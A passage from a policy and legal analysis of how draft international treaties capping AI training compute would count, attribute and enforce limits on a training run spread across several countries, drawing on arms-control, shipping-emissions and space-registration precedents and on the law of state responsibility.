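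Article I may cover the host state even if its cloud company isn't conducting the training. Under that article, parties agree not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), as the agreement describes those activities. Housing and powering 40% of a prohibited run is arguably such an activity. But Article I is a general clause about the treaty's purpose, and a government accused of violating it would argue that Article IV sets out the specific rule for training.

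### Wording written for one site

The approval procedure makes most sense for a run in one building. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are "physically present at the training facility". Other clauses let the treaty body's staff review code and data "at the training facility" and forbid inspectors from removing storage devices or data from it.

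A smaller version of the example stays within the ceiling and leaves out C, with 0.8 × 10^23 FLOP in A and 0.7 × 10^23 in B. The draft doesn't specify whether the inspectors would go to A, B or both. Sending them to the developer's offices in D might make more sense, because they could see the plan for the whole run there, but those offices contain no training chips. If the inspectors approved the work in A and refused it in B, it would be unclear whether the developer had permission for a smaller run or for none.

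The reporting rule has a similar problem. Each party must report the runs that entities within its jurisdiction conduct, so on a broad reading A, B and D would all report this one. Under the draft, each report must include the "total FLOP to be used", so A's report should give the size of the whole run, not only A's share. A would have to get that number, and all the code and data, from a company in another country.

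These difficulties come from the procedure, not from the idea of a ceiling. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, has another version of the draft. Its Article IV contains the same promises not to conduct or permit prohibited runs, but it doesn't require inspectors at a facility. Approval is automatic if the treaty body doesn't respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time. A central procedure like this would suit a run at several sites better, although it would rely more heavily on the developer's paperwork.

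### The duty to report and halt

Article IV also requires a party that discovers a run "above the designated thresholds", through its own checks or otherwise, to report it to the treaty body and halt it if it is still going on. This duty doesn't mention jurisdiction, so it fills part of the gap left by the word "conduct". Once A's government knows that a run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP is using a data centre in its territory, it can't excuse itself by saying that the developer is a foreign company.

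Read literally, the duty would require E to halt a prohibited run in C if E's intelligence service discovered it, although E has no lawful authority to close a building in another country. Under a more sensible reading, every party would have to report what it finds but halt only what it has the authority to stop. A could still halt only its own site, and the software described earlier would let the run continue in B and C. D could order the developer to stop everywhere, so a report from A might achieve more than halting the site in A.

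The duty also depends on what A has discovered. Its own records show 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the ceiling. If "designated thresholds" includes the lower level of 10^22, an undeclared job of that size would trigger the duty even if A didn't know about the other sites. If the phrase means only the ceilings, A has no duty until someone tells it about the rest of the run. The plural fits either reading, since there are separate ceilings for training and post-training.

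### Miotti's wording

Miotti proposes that each party "prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the ceiling. This sentence has no territorial limit and doesn't mention jurisdiction. A later article makes states responsible for regulating developers who engage in dangerous activities "under said State Party's jurisdiction", but doesn't define jurisdiction.

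Including possession matters for a run in several states because every host in the example has a full copy of the model. Once the total passes 10^24 FLOP, A and B each have a system on their territory that they have promised to prohibit, and nobody needs to establish who conducted the run. But the host governments would still need to know the total, and a promise to prohibit something is mainly a promise to pass a law. Miotti adds several more practical duties. Parties must monitor AI development, investigate credible threats and report suspected dangerous development to the United Nations Security Council. They must also report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and develop and test plans for stopping a run before it crosses the ceiling or immediately afterwards.

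This draft also assumes in places that AI development happens in one country. It defines a whistleblower as someone who reports dangerous development to a trusted international agency or to "the State within whose borders" the work takes place. An engineer in D who learned of the example run could report it to two such states among the parties, A and B, and her own government might not be one of them.

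## Whose limit a shared run counts against

If the agreement replaced its per-run ceiling with a national allowance of 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year for each party, the example run would be lawful, but its 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP would have to count against some party's allowance. Neither draft treaty has a rule for this. Negotiators and lawmakers have solved similar problems in quite different ways for tanks stationed abroad, warships built for foreign navies, ships sailing in and out of the European Union, and satellites that several countries launch together.

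### Five possible rules

A treaty could count a shared run in at least five ways:

- Host rule: each host state counts the FLOP that chips on its territory perform.
- Home rule: the developer's home state counts the whole run, wherever the chips are.
- Full-count rule: every party that hosts or directs part of the run counts all of it.
- Split rule: a formula divides the run. In the version below, half goes to the home state and the hosts share the other half in proportion to the FLOP on their territory.
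- Designated-state rule: the parties involved choose one of themselves to count the whole run.

The table applies each rule to the example run, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP. State C has no column because it is not a party and so has no allowance. State E has no column either, because counting by the origin of the chips would be a sixth rule with its own problems.

| Rule | A (host) | B (host) | D (home) | Total entered | Missing or extra |
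|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.5 | C's 0.5 missing |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | None |
| Full-count | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 extra |
| Split | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.75 | C's 0.25 missing |
| Designated-state | 2.0 if chosen | 2.0 if chosen | 2.0 if chosen | 2.0 | None |

For a treaty about safety, counting the same work several times is probably a lesser fault than leaving part of a run uncounted. If part of a run is uncounted, the parties can all stay within their allowances while the real total grows. Repeated counting makes the limit tighter than intended. Under the full-count rule, A, B and D would use up 6.0 × 10^24 of their combined 15 × 10^24 FLOP for 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP of actual training. That wastes allowance and penalises countries for working together, but it doesn't let anyone train more than the treaty permits.

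### Tanks stationed abroad

In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Some of these weapons were on an ally's territory, so the treaty had to settle whose limit they counted against. Its text, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), follows something close to the home rule. Each state had to limit "its" weapons across the whole area, and forces stationed abroad still belonged to the state that sent them, so an American tank in Germany counted towards the American total.

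A state still needed the host country's agreement to station forces there. When states temporarily sent extra forces to the northern and southern edges of the area, both the sending and receiving states had to notify the other parties.

The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), would have revised the treaty to add a host rule alongside this one. Every weapon limited by the treaty in the area would still have counted against some party's national ceiling. Each country would also have had a territorial ceiling for tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, covering its own weapons at home and any that other parties kept there with its permission. A country with a territorial ceiling of 1,000 tanks and 700 of its own at home could have admitted 300 foreign tanks.

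The American tank in Germany would then count under the American national ceiling and again under the German territorial ceiling. This isn't double counting in the harmful sense, because nobody adds the two kinds of ceiling together. (National greenhouse-gas inventories are a more familiar example of territorial counting, since they cover the emissions from within a country's borders.)

The territorial ceilings never took effect. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reports that only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified the revision, because NATO members first wanted Russia to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. The original treaty, which had a simpler count, operated for years. Graef credits it with helping to destroy more than 70,000 weapons, though some estimates are nearer 50,000, and the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional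 Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports more than 4,000 on-site inspections. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty in response. Graef traces the collapse to disagreements over Russia's place in Europe, so the collapse is weak evidence against the counting rules.

When a foreign tank leaves Germany, it frees a place under Germany's territorial ceiling, but FLOP already performed stay in the year's total. An exemption that is harmless for tanks could therefore leave a serious gap in a limit on training. The 1999 text would have exempted weapons in transit from territorial ceilings for up to 21 days in any one country and 42 days in total. If training had the same exemption, a developer working at the pace of A's site could spend 21 days in each of two countries and perform about 0.56 × 10^24 FLOP that counted towards neither country's ceiling.

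### Warships built for foreign navies

The Washington Naval Treaty's national tonnage totals applied to each power's own navy, but its limit of 35,000 tons for a single battleship also covered ships built for other countries. Under Article V, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), no larger ship could be "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. A 40,000-ton battleship that a British yard built for Japan would have put both countries in breach, each for the whole ship.

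Among these treaties, Article V comes closest to the full-count rule. The rule caused no problem there because the parties compared each ship with a per-ship ceiling and did not add tonnages together. If applied to each country's total tonnage, the same rule would have counted the full 35,000 tons of a single lawful ship against both Britain and Japan. A compute treaty could likewise hold every party involved responsible for a run above the per-run ceiling, but count a lawful run only once against national allowances.

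Several other articles dealt with ways around the totals. Article XV applied the limits on size and guns to warships that a party's yards built for countries outside the treaty. Under Article XVI, the party had to tell the other parties when such a contract was signed and when work began. Article XVII barred a party at war from taking over a warship it was building for another country. Without it, a country could have kept a reserve fleet in its shipyards under foreign names. Article XVIII barred parties from selling or giving warships to foreign navies.

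Hosts of a training run would have a similar opportunity under the home rule. State A's government could seize the copy of the model on its territory and gain a model that counted entirely against D's limit. An equivalent of Article XVII would prohibit this. D could also pass the finished model to a country that had used up its own allowance, which an equivalent of Article XVIII would help prevent. Both rules would be harder to enforce than the original articles, because the owner of a copied model still has it and may not notice the theft.

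### Voyages that start or end outside the EU

The EU's emissions trading system requires companies to surrender an allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and since 2024 it has covered large ships. Under *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), as amended up to March 2024, the share of a ship's emissions that counts depends on its route. All emissions count on voyages between two EU ports and while a ship is in an EU port, and half count on voyages between an EU port and an outside port. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *FAQ* describes the system as "flag-neutral and route-based", so a ship's country of registration does not affect the share.

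Counting half is a political choice that leaves room for the country at the other end to act. *70 Amendments of Henna VIRKKUNEN related to 2021/0211(COD)*, a set of changes to the draft law proposed by a member of the European Parliament, explains that the outside country can decide what to do about the remaining emissions. If that country does nothing, half the voyage's emissions count nowhere, as does C's 0.25 × 10^24 FLOP in the table. Under the directive, if the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has not adopted a comparable global measure by 2028, the European Commission must examine whether the EU should count more than half. But if the EU counted the whole voyage and the other country began to count its half, together they would count 150% of the emissions.

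The directive also addresses ships that add a stop to shorten the voyage that counts. Suppose a ship from Asia emits 1,000 tonnes on its way to an EU port, so 500 tonnes count. If it stops at a port just outside the EU with 5% of the voyage left, only half of the last 50 tonnes counts, which is 25. The European Union therefore ignores a container ship's stop at certain listed ports and treats the voyage as continuing. A port is listed if it is less than 300 nautical miles from an EU port and more than 65% of its container traffic is transferred from one ship to another, unless its country effectively applies equivalent measures. A compute treaty that used a split rule would need similar provisions, because developers can choose where each stage of training takes place.

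A training run is harder to split than a voyage. A voyage has two ends, which makes half a natural compromise, but a run has one developer and any number of hosts. If h is the home state's share in the formula, the amount missing from the example run is

(1 − h) × 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP

If h is a half, 0.25 × 10^24 FLOP goes uncounted. If h is a quarter, the uncounted amount rises to 0.375 × 10^24 FLOP and D's entry drops to 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP. States that mostly host data centres would want a large h, and states with many developers would want a small one.

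The European Union also had an easier task than countries negotiating a treaty with national allowances would have. Its member states share a single Union-wide quantity of allowances, so the formula only has to separate the EU's part of a voyage from everyone else's, without dividing that part between, say, Spain and the Netherlands.

### Satellites with several launching states

The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in 1975, uses a designated-state rule. Its definition of a "launching State" includes any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility from which the launch takes place. When an object has several launching states, Article II requires them to choose one of them to register it. That state then sends details to the United Nations, including the place of launch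 and the names of all the launching states, so the others remain on record.

The definition fits the example run fairly well. A, B and C provide territory, B also provides a state-owned facility, and D's company procures the work. But a treaty would have to restrict the choice of state to parties. Otherwise the states involved could pick C, a non-party, and the run would not count against any state's allowance.

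The convention has no fallback if the launching states disagree. That gap could matter much more for computation, because accepting the example run would use up 40% of a state's allowance for the year, while registering a satellite doesn't use up any allowance. The EU's shipping rules do have fallbacks for a related task, choosing the one member state that supervises each shipping company. The job goes to the member state where the company is registered. If the company is registered outside the EU, the job goes to the member state where its relevant voyages made the most port calls over the previous four years, or, if it has no such record, to a member state where its first relevant voyage began or ended. A similar rule would assign the example run to D, the developer's home state, or, if D were outside the agreement, to A, the party with the largest share of the work.

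Free choice of which state's limit a run counts against would in effect create a market in allowances. A might accept the entry in return for the data centre, or D might pay a country with no AI industry to accept it. This needn't be a problem, since the total stays at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would let rich states pay to get around the limits on their own developers. The OSCE text restricted such transfers. A party could raise its national ceiling only if one or more others lowered theirs by the same amount. Without everyone's consent, it could add at most 40 tanks or 20% of its ceiling in five years, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 150 tanks.

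Countries that share a project could also share an account. The Registration Convention treats an intergovernmental organisation as a state if it accepts the convention's obligations and most of its members are parties to both the convention and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele suggest building their proposed European training network on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an existing European supercomputing partnership. If participating governments moved part of their allowances to such a body, they could enter the whole run in its account without dividing it. Under the full-count rule, by contrast, each of ten participating countries would have to enter the whole run in its own account.

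### Who gains by moving

A developer can move its training to chips in another country, or move the company itself. The table shows how much of the example run the parties would record in each case, in units of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that only parties can be designated under the designated-state rule.

| Rule | Original run | All chips in C, developer in D | Developer in C, chips as before |
|---|---|---|---|
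| Host | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Home | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Full-count | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Split | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Designated-state | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the chips and the company both moved to C, all five rules would give zero.

Both the host rule and the home rule would also let developers use another party's allowance. Under the host rule, D's developers could train models in A and B with 10 × 10^24 FLOP in a year and leave D's own 5 × 10^24 untouched. Under the home rule, a developer could incorporate a subsidiary in any party with allowance to spare, and a host could build as many data centres for foreign customers as it liked. A split rule weakens both incentives but does not remove them.

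The full-count rule encourages developers to keep a run in one country. If D's developer trained the same model entirely at home, the total entered would fall from 6.0 to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule would also penalize small contributions heavily, since a party that hosted 1% of the run would perform 0.02 × 10^24 FLOP but lose 2.0 × 10^24 from its allowance. A hostile developer could deliberately reduce a country's allowance this way by renting a few chips there without disclosing the size of the run.

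The rules also require different records. For the host rule, a government needs the number of chips at each site, their speed and the hours they ran, plus evidence that they were training a model rather than answering users' questions. For the home rule, the developer's parameter and token counts are enough to calculate the total, including C's part. The split rule requires both sets of records. The full-count and designated-state rules require the whole run's total and a reliable list of the states involved. A site that joins for only a few days could easily be missing from that list.

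The two methods of calculation may also give different answers. Developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, and estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. A data centre that reported all its chip-hours would also include failed attempts and later training. Before the parties could use a split rule, they would have to agree on which work to count, much as the Washington treaty prescribed one way of measuring tonnage for all five navies.

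### The cases for host and home

The host rule's main advantage is that the government that counts the FLOP can also inspect the chips and switch them off. A can compare the operator's figures with the hardware and the electricity bill, whoever the customer is. D has no right to enter a building in A, so if D counted the run, it would have to rely on figures from a company it may want to protect.

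A host state can count the training done on its territory, even though developers can easily move work between data centres. The Arms Control Association reports that NATO rejected Russian proposals for territorial limits on combat aircraft and attack helicopters because the mobility of these weapons would make the limits unverifiable. A developer can move training work even faster than an air force can move planes, which makes it hard to predict a host's total for the year. But the chips stay where they are, and the operator can record the hours they run, so the host can add up the hours afterwards.

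A harder objection to answer is that the host rule limits the wrong country. A national allowance is presumably meant to restrain how much AI each country develops, but in the example D's company gets the model while A and B lose allowance. The hosts could gain some control over D's developers by refusing foreign work or charging for it. But a country with no AI developers of its own has little use for its allowance and good reason to sell it.

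This is the best reason to prefer the home rule, which counts the run against the limit of the state that benefits from it. The rule is also practical because the developer is the only participant that knows the run's total compute, including the 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP in C, where no party can send an inspector. The CFE Treaty suggests that states can accept such a rule even when what they are counting is in another country.

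The comparison with tanks is limited because a tank belongs to a government, while a developer is usually a private company that can change its address. The EU's shipping rules partly address this by keeping the supervising state the same until the Commission updates its list, even if the company has moved its registration. For companies that move within the EU, those updates come every two years. A compute treaty could likewise fix a run's home state when training starts. This would stop a company from leaving partway through a run, but it wouldn't cover a company that was outside the agreement from the start. A and B could then host 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of that company's training without any of it counting against any state's limit.

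D's difficulty in checking its own company's figures is less serious. A and B could report the work done at their sites even if it didn't count against their limits, as states receiving temporary deployments had to do under the CFE Treaty.

Each rule covers the other's main gap, so using both and keeping separate totals, as the 1999 revision would have done, may be the most robust arrangement. D would enter 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP under a national ceiling for its developers. A and B would enter 0.8 and 0.7 × 10^24 under territorial ceilings for their data centres. Moving the chips to C would not change D's entry, and moving the company would not change A's or B's. However, states would have to negotiate a second set of limits and check a second set of records, and the CFE states never tried this arrangement.

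### Why a per-run ceiling needs the total

Enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run requires knowing the size of the whole run, whichever of these rules applies. Under the host rule, A's and B's entries are both below the ceiling. Under the split rule, D's entry is exactly at the ceiling, and A's and B's are less than half of it. The individual entries therefore make the run look lawful under either rule.

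Adding the entries together helps only sometimes. A's and B's shares total 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to reveal the breach if the treaty body knows that they belong to the same run. But if the developer moved more of the work to C, so that A hosted 0.5, B 0.4 and C 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the parties' entries under the host rule would total only 0.9 × 10^24. Under the full-count rule, a lawful run of 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP with the same three parties would produce entries that total 1.2 × 10^24, and a treaty body that added them would wrongly find a breach.

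The home, full-count and designated-state rules do put 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP in at least one party's accounts, but only because someone has already worked out the total. Each party would therefore need to report both the amount that counts against its allowance and the size of the whole run. It would also need to give an identifier for the run shared by every state involved, like the registration number the Registration Convention requires for each satellite. A would report 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP against its allowance under the host rule, or none under the home rule, and under either rule it would report a total of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the run.

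## When the developer's home state is responsible

Under the home rule, the example run would use 40% of State D's annual allowance. That alone wouldn't put D in breach, because a state answers for its own conduct and the developer is a private company. D would be responsible if the law treated the company as acting for the government, or if the government had breached a duty to control the company.

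### The two elements of a wrongful act

The general rules are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts treat several of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did so in its advisory opinion on seabed mining, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

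Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions are met:

- the conduct is attributable to the state under international law, and
- the conduct breaches an international obligation of that state.

A state's failure to act counts as conduct. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew or must have known about mines in its waters and did not warn other countries. A breach does not require damage or an intention to harm, unless the particular obligation does. If a compute agreement required each party to pass a law against runs above the ceiling, D would breach it by not passing one, even if no company in D ever trained a model.

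The Commission leaves it to each treaty to set the standard of care. If D had accepted a national allowance, promising to keep its companies' combined training below 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the relevant conduct would be D's own failure to stay below that total. The drafters would therefore have to specify whether exceeding the figure is enough for a breach, or whether D could defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable care.

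### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Four of the Commission's articles could make a training run the act of a state.

| Article | Whose conduct it covers | Example from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, at any level of government | A defence ministry trains a model itself |
| 5 | Other bodies with governmental authority under national law, when they use it | A company with the legal power to license training approves a prohibited run |
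| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A developer trains a model on a minister's orders |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | A government takes over a company's run and declares it a national project |

Incorporation in a state is not among the grounds for attributing a company's conduct to that state. The International Law Commission acknowledges that international law could in theory attribute to a state the conduct of every person and company linked to it. The Commission says the law does not do this because responsibility should cover only what the state does as an organisation, and because private people often act on their own account.

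State ownership isn't enough either. Baetens (2021) explains that a state-owned company is a separate legal person, so its home state in principle does not answer for what it does. The Berne Union, an association of credit and investment insurers, says on its page *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* that international law attributes such a company's conduct to the state only exceptionally. Under Article 5, the state answers for the company's conduct when the company was using public powers. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, where the state answers for how the company uses those powers but not for how it sells tickets.

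The rule is much stricter for a true state organ. A ministry's conduct counts as the state's even when purely commercial, and a government can't avoid this by denying official status to a body that in fact functions as one of its organs. Under Article 7, a state also answers for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If D's national laboratory had orders to stop at 10^24 FLOP but continued to 2.0 × 10^24, the excess would still be D's act.

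The parties to a compute agreement could write a different rule, since the Commission's articles give way to special rules that states agree on. For example, each party could accept responsibility for every run by a company incorporated in its territory. That would end arguments about who controlled the developer. But it would put D in breach even when a company had deceived a careful regulator, and countries with large AI industries might refuse to join on those terms.

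### How much control is enough

Article 8 is the most likely basis for attributing a private developer's conduct to its government, and the hardest question under it is what counts as control. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for breaches of the laws of war by the contras, rebels whom it funded and supported. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. Heavy subsidies and general control over a force that depended on American help were not enough.

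The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the Tadić case in 1999, asking whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of armed forces fighting in Bosnia. Paying for and equipping the forces was not enough to meet this test, but also helping to plan and supervise their military operations was. The Commission points out that the tribunal was trying individuals for crimes, not deciding whether a state was responsible.

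The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese 2007) reports that the court applied the effective control test, held that the overall control test did not apply, and found that the killings were not attributable to the Yugoslav state. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie 2007) explains that the court nevertheless found Serbia in breach for failing to prevent the genocide of more than 7,000 people.

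D should therefore expect the effective control test to apply in a dispute with another state. A training run is easier to control from a distance than a rebel army, and a government with access to the software could follow every step. But access alone would not meet the test, because the government must direct the work that breaks the rule.

### Four versions of the example

If a private company in D plans and pays for the run itself, the run isn't attributable to D, even if the company is D's largest employer or received public money to buy chips. Under Nicaragua, subsidies don't amount to control, and even the Tadić test requires more than funding and equipment. If D's regulator knew about the run and did nothing, that omission would be D's own conduct and might breach the agreement, but the training would still be the company's act.

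When a developer trains a model under a defence contract, whether the run is D's act depends on what the contract specifies. If D's defence ministry orders a model with 33.3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, it has ordered a run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, even if nobody at the ministry calculated that figure. The developer is acting on instructions, so the run is D's act. If the contract only requires a model that translates intercepted messages to a certain standard, and the developer chooses the size, the ministry has bought a product and the decision to exceed the ceiling was probably the developer's own.

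Between these cases, the two control tests could lead to different results. Suppose ministry officials help plan the project and review its progress every month, but let the company's engineers decide how much training to do. Their involvement might amount to overall control, if the Tadić test applied to companies at all, but it probably isn't effective control of the decision to exceed the ceiling.

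The contract could also tell the developer to stay below 10^24 FLOP. If the developer exceeded that limit anyway, D would probably not be responsible for the excess, because Article 7 covers disobedience by state organs and bodies with public powers, not by ordinary contractors, and Article 8 does not cover conduct outside the state's direction or control. D would be responsible if its own laboratory disobeyed the same instruction. The ministry's signing of the contract is also an act of D, and could itself be a breach if the agreement forbids parties to commission or support prohibited runs.

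If the developer intends to stop at the halfway point, 10^24 FLOP, but D's government orders it to finish, the company is acting on D's instructions from then on, and everything above the ceiling is attributable to D. Article 8 has no territorial limit, so D answers for the remaining 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP in A, 0.35 × 10^24 in B and 0.25 × 10^24 in C, even though the chips are abroad.

The timing of the order can matter. If D gave the order when the run had already reached 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, its instructions would cover only the last 0.4 × 10^24. The first 0.6 × 10^24 above the ceiling would become D's act only if D adopted it under Article 11, expressly or through its behaviour. Taking possession of the model and presenting the whole run as a government programme might well be enough. A minister's praise for the company probably wouldn't be, because the state has to adopt the conduct as its own.

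If B's state-owned data centre is a separate company that rents chips to anyone who pays, its business resembles the railway's ticket sales, and B's ownership doesn't make the rental B's act. The rental is B's act, even on commercial terms, if the data centre is a department of B's science ministry or if B's government instructs the company to take this particular customer. Even then, B has only rented out chips, and whether that counts as conducting the run depends on the wording of the international agreement.

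So B could reduce its exposure by moving its computers from a ministry into a company. Baetens raises the general concern that governments might use state-owned companies to get around their obligations. The law of attribution only partly addresses this, through its rule on bodies that in fact act as state organs. Treaties usually deal with the rest by giving states duties over companies whether or not they own them. The next section covers B's duties as a host, while D's duties concern a company working abroad.

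### A duty over nationals anywhere

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaties from which Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil took principles for their draft, contains a duty of this kind. The OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons), which oversees the convention, stresses that national laws are important because the treaty covers private chemical companies as well as government facilities. Under Article VII, each party must:

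- prohibit people and companies from carrying out banned activities on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, and make such activities a crime;
- not permit those activities in any place under its control;
- extend its criminal law to banned activities by its own nationals anywhere in the world.

Only the third duty applies abroad on the basis of nationality, and it covers "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a compute agreement copied it word for word, D would have to make it a crime for a D citizen to work on a prohibited run at the site in A. The duty would not cover a foreign engineer at the same site, or the company itself unless the company acted on D's territory or otherwise came under D's jurisdiction. In the example, the developer's staff direct the run from D, so the first duty would cover them. To cover a company that did all its work abroad, the drafters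 would need to add companies to the third duty.

Many governments have also been slow to pass such laws. OPCW (2024) counted 131 parties, or 68%, whose laws fully covered conduct abroad, compared with 153, or 79%, that had fully enacted the prohibition on chemical weapons. If compute laws followed the same pattern, then decades after a treaty about a third of parties would still lack full legal powers over their nationals' training runs abroad.

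### The seabed opinion

The 2011 advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) deals more directly with companies. A private company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. The company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and, if another state or that state's nationals effectively control it, from that state too. Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsored a mining company in 2008, then worried that damage claims could exceed what it could pay. Its proposal led the International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, to ask the tribunal's chamber about sponsoring states' obligations and liability.

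The treaty gives sponsors a "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules. The chamber read this as a duty of due diligence. A sponsor must use adequate means and make its best efforts, but it doesn't have to guarantee that the company complies. If the company breaks the rules, international law does not attribute the violation to the sponsor. The sponsor is liable only for its own failure to take proper measures, and only if that failure caused damage.

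The duty is still demanding, because a sponsor must keep laws and administrative measures in force for as long as the company's contract lasts, and must supervise compliance and enforce the rules. Riskier activities call for greater care, and the required standard can rise as scientific knowledge improves. A sponsor can't ignore plausible signs of danger, even if the evidence is incomplete. Rich and poor countries have the same general duty, because otherwise companies could set up subsidiaries in lenient states "of convenience". AI developers could do the same under the home rule.

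The comparison is imperfect because seabed sponsors choose their role, while D has only allowed a company to register there. The chamber noted that the treaty doesn't treat nationality and control as sufficient unless the state also chooses to sponsor. A compute agreement could remove this difference by requiring a state sponsor for every run above, say, 10^22 FLOP, which would also identify the responsible home state before training began. If the developer in D worked through a subsidiary incorporated in A, both A and D would have to sponsor the run, so D couldn't avoid its duties by pointing to the subsidiary's nationality.

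Scher and colleagues propose slightly different wording, in which the parties promise to "not permit" prohibited runs. This probably works in much the same way as "ensure", which the chamber read as a middle course between blaming the state for every private violation and never holding it to account for them. An accuser could argue that "not permit" is absolute, so that any run above the ceiling by a company within D's jurisdiction puts D in breach. But it would be odd to say that a government permitted a run that it had banned and had failed to detect despite careful supervision.

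The seabed treaty's damage requirement should not carry over to a compute agreement. The chamber described that requirement as an exception to the general law. A prohibited training run may cause no measurable harm, and a compute agreement would achieve little if D faced no consequences for breaching its duty until a model caused a disaster.

### What D must do about work in A, B and C

If D has a duty of due diligence over the developer, its law must count computation abroad. A statute that limited only training on chips in D would count zero FLOP for the example run, and under Article 3 of the Commission's articles, D couldn't plead the gap in its own law as a defence. The law must also cover the 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP in C, even though C is outside the agreement, because D's duty applies to the company wherever it trains.

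D can do most of the checking at home. Before training starts, it can require the developer to declare the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the location of every site. D can use the first two figures to calculate the total, 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and refuse permission without visiting a data centre. This makes ignorance a weaker defence for D than for A or B, whose own records cover only their shares of the run.

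A developer could also lie, declaring 5 trillion tokens, which would put the run at the ceiling, and then training on 10 trillion. A regulator that filed the declaration and never checked it would probably have failed in its duty, since due diligence includes a degree of vigilance in enforcing the rules. If D had regularly checked the training logs and the company had falsified them skilfully, D would probably have done enough. The run would still break D's own law, but D would not be internationally responsible for it.

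The chamber recognised that its approach leaves a similar gap when a careful state owes nothing and the company can't pay for the damage. It suggested that the seabed authority consider a trust fund. For a prohibited model, compensation would matter less than a duty to act once the run is discovered. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, includes a duty to report the run and halt it. Once D learned the true total, it would have to order the developer to stop at all three sites, and further delay would itself be a breach by D.

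D would also have duties that don't depend on the company's behaviour, such as reporting the run to the treaty body. Under the seabed rules, a sponsoring state that neglects such a direct duty cannot excuse itself by showing that it supervised its company well.

### Where D's power to enforce stops

A state can make rules for its companies' conduct abroad, but it generally can't enforce them on another state's territory without that state's consent. D can fine the developer, search its offices, question its directors and freeze its bank accounts. D can't send inspectors into the data centre in A, seize chips in B or cut off the power in C.

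This limit matters less than it seems as long as the company obeys. The developer's engineers direct the training software at all three sites, so an order to the company in D can end the work in C without C's help. If the program that merges the sites' updates runs on machines in D, D's authorities can also shut it down themselves. The sites could keep training separately for a while, but they could not combine their results until someone set up a replacement.

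If the company refuses, D needs the host states' help. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to cooperate and to give each other legal assistance. A similar clause would let D ask A and B to preserve logs, hand over records and close their sites. C would have no such obligation, and it could forbid the data centre's operator to comply with foreign orders.

The hardest case is a developer whose directors leave for C with a copy of the model while the company remains registered in D. D could seize what the company had left behind and prosecute anyone who came back, but it couldn't stop the chips in C. D would not breach a duty of due diligence merely because the run continued. A tribunal would look at what D had done while the directors were still in the country and the planned total was already on file.

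## What a host state owes when foreigners direct the job

State A's government neither ordered nor paid for the example run. A data-centre company in A rented chips to a customer from State D and recorded a job of 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the ceiling. On those facts, the run isn't A's act. A could still be in breach if it failed to take reasonable care over what foreigners do on its territory.

### Where the duty comes from

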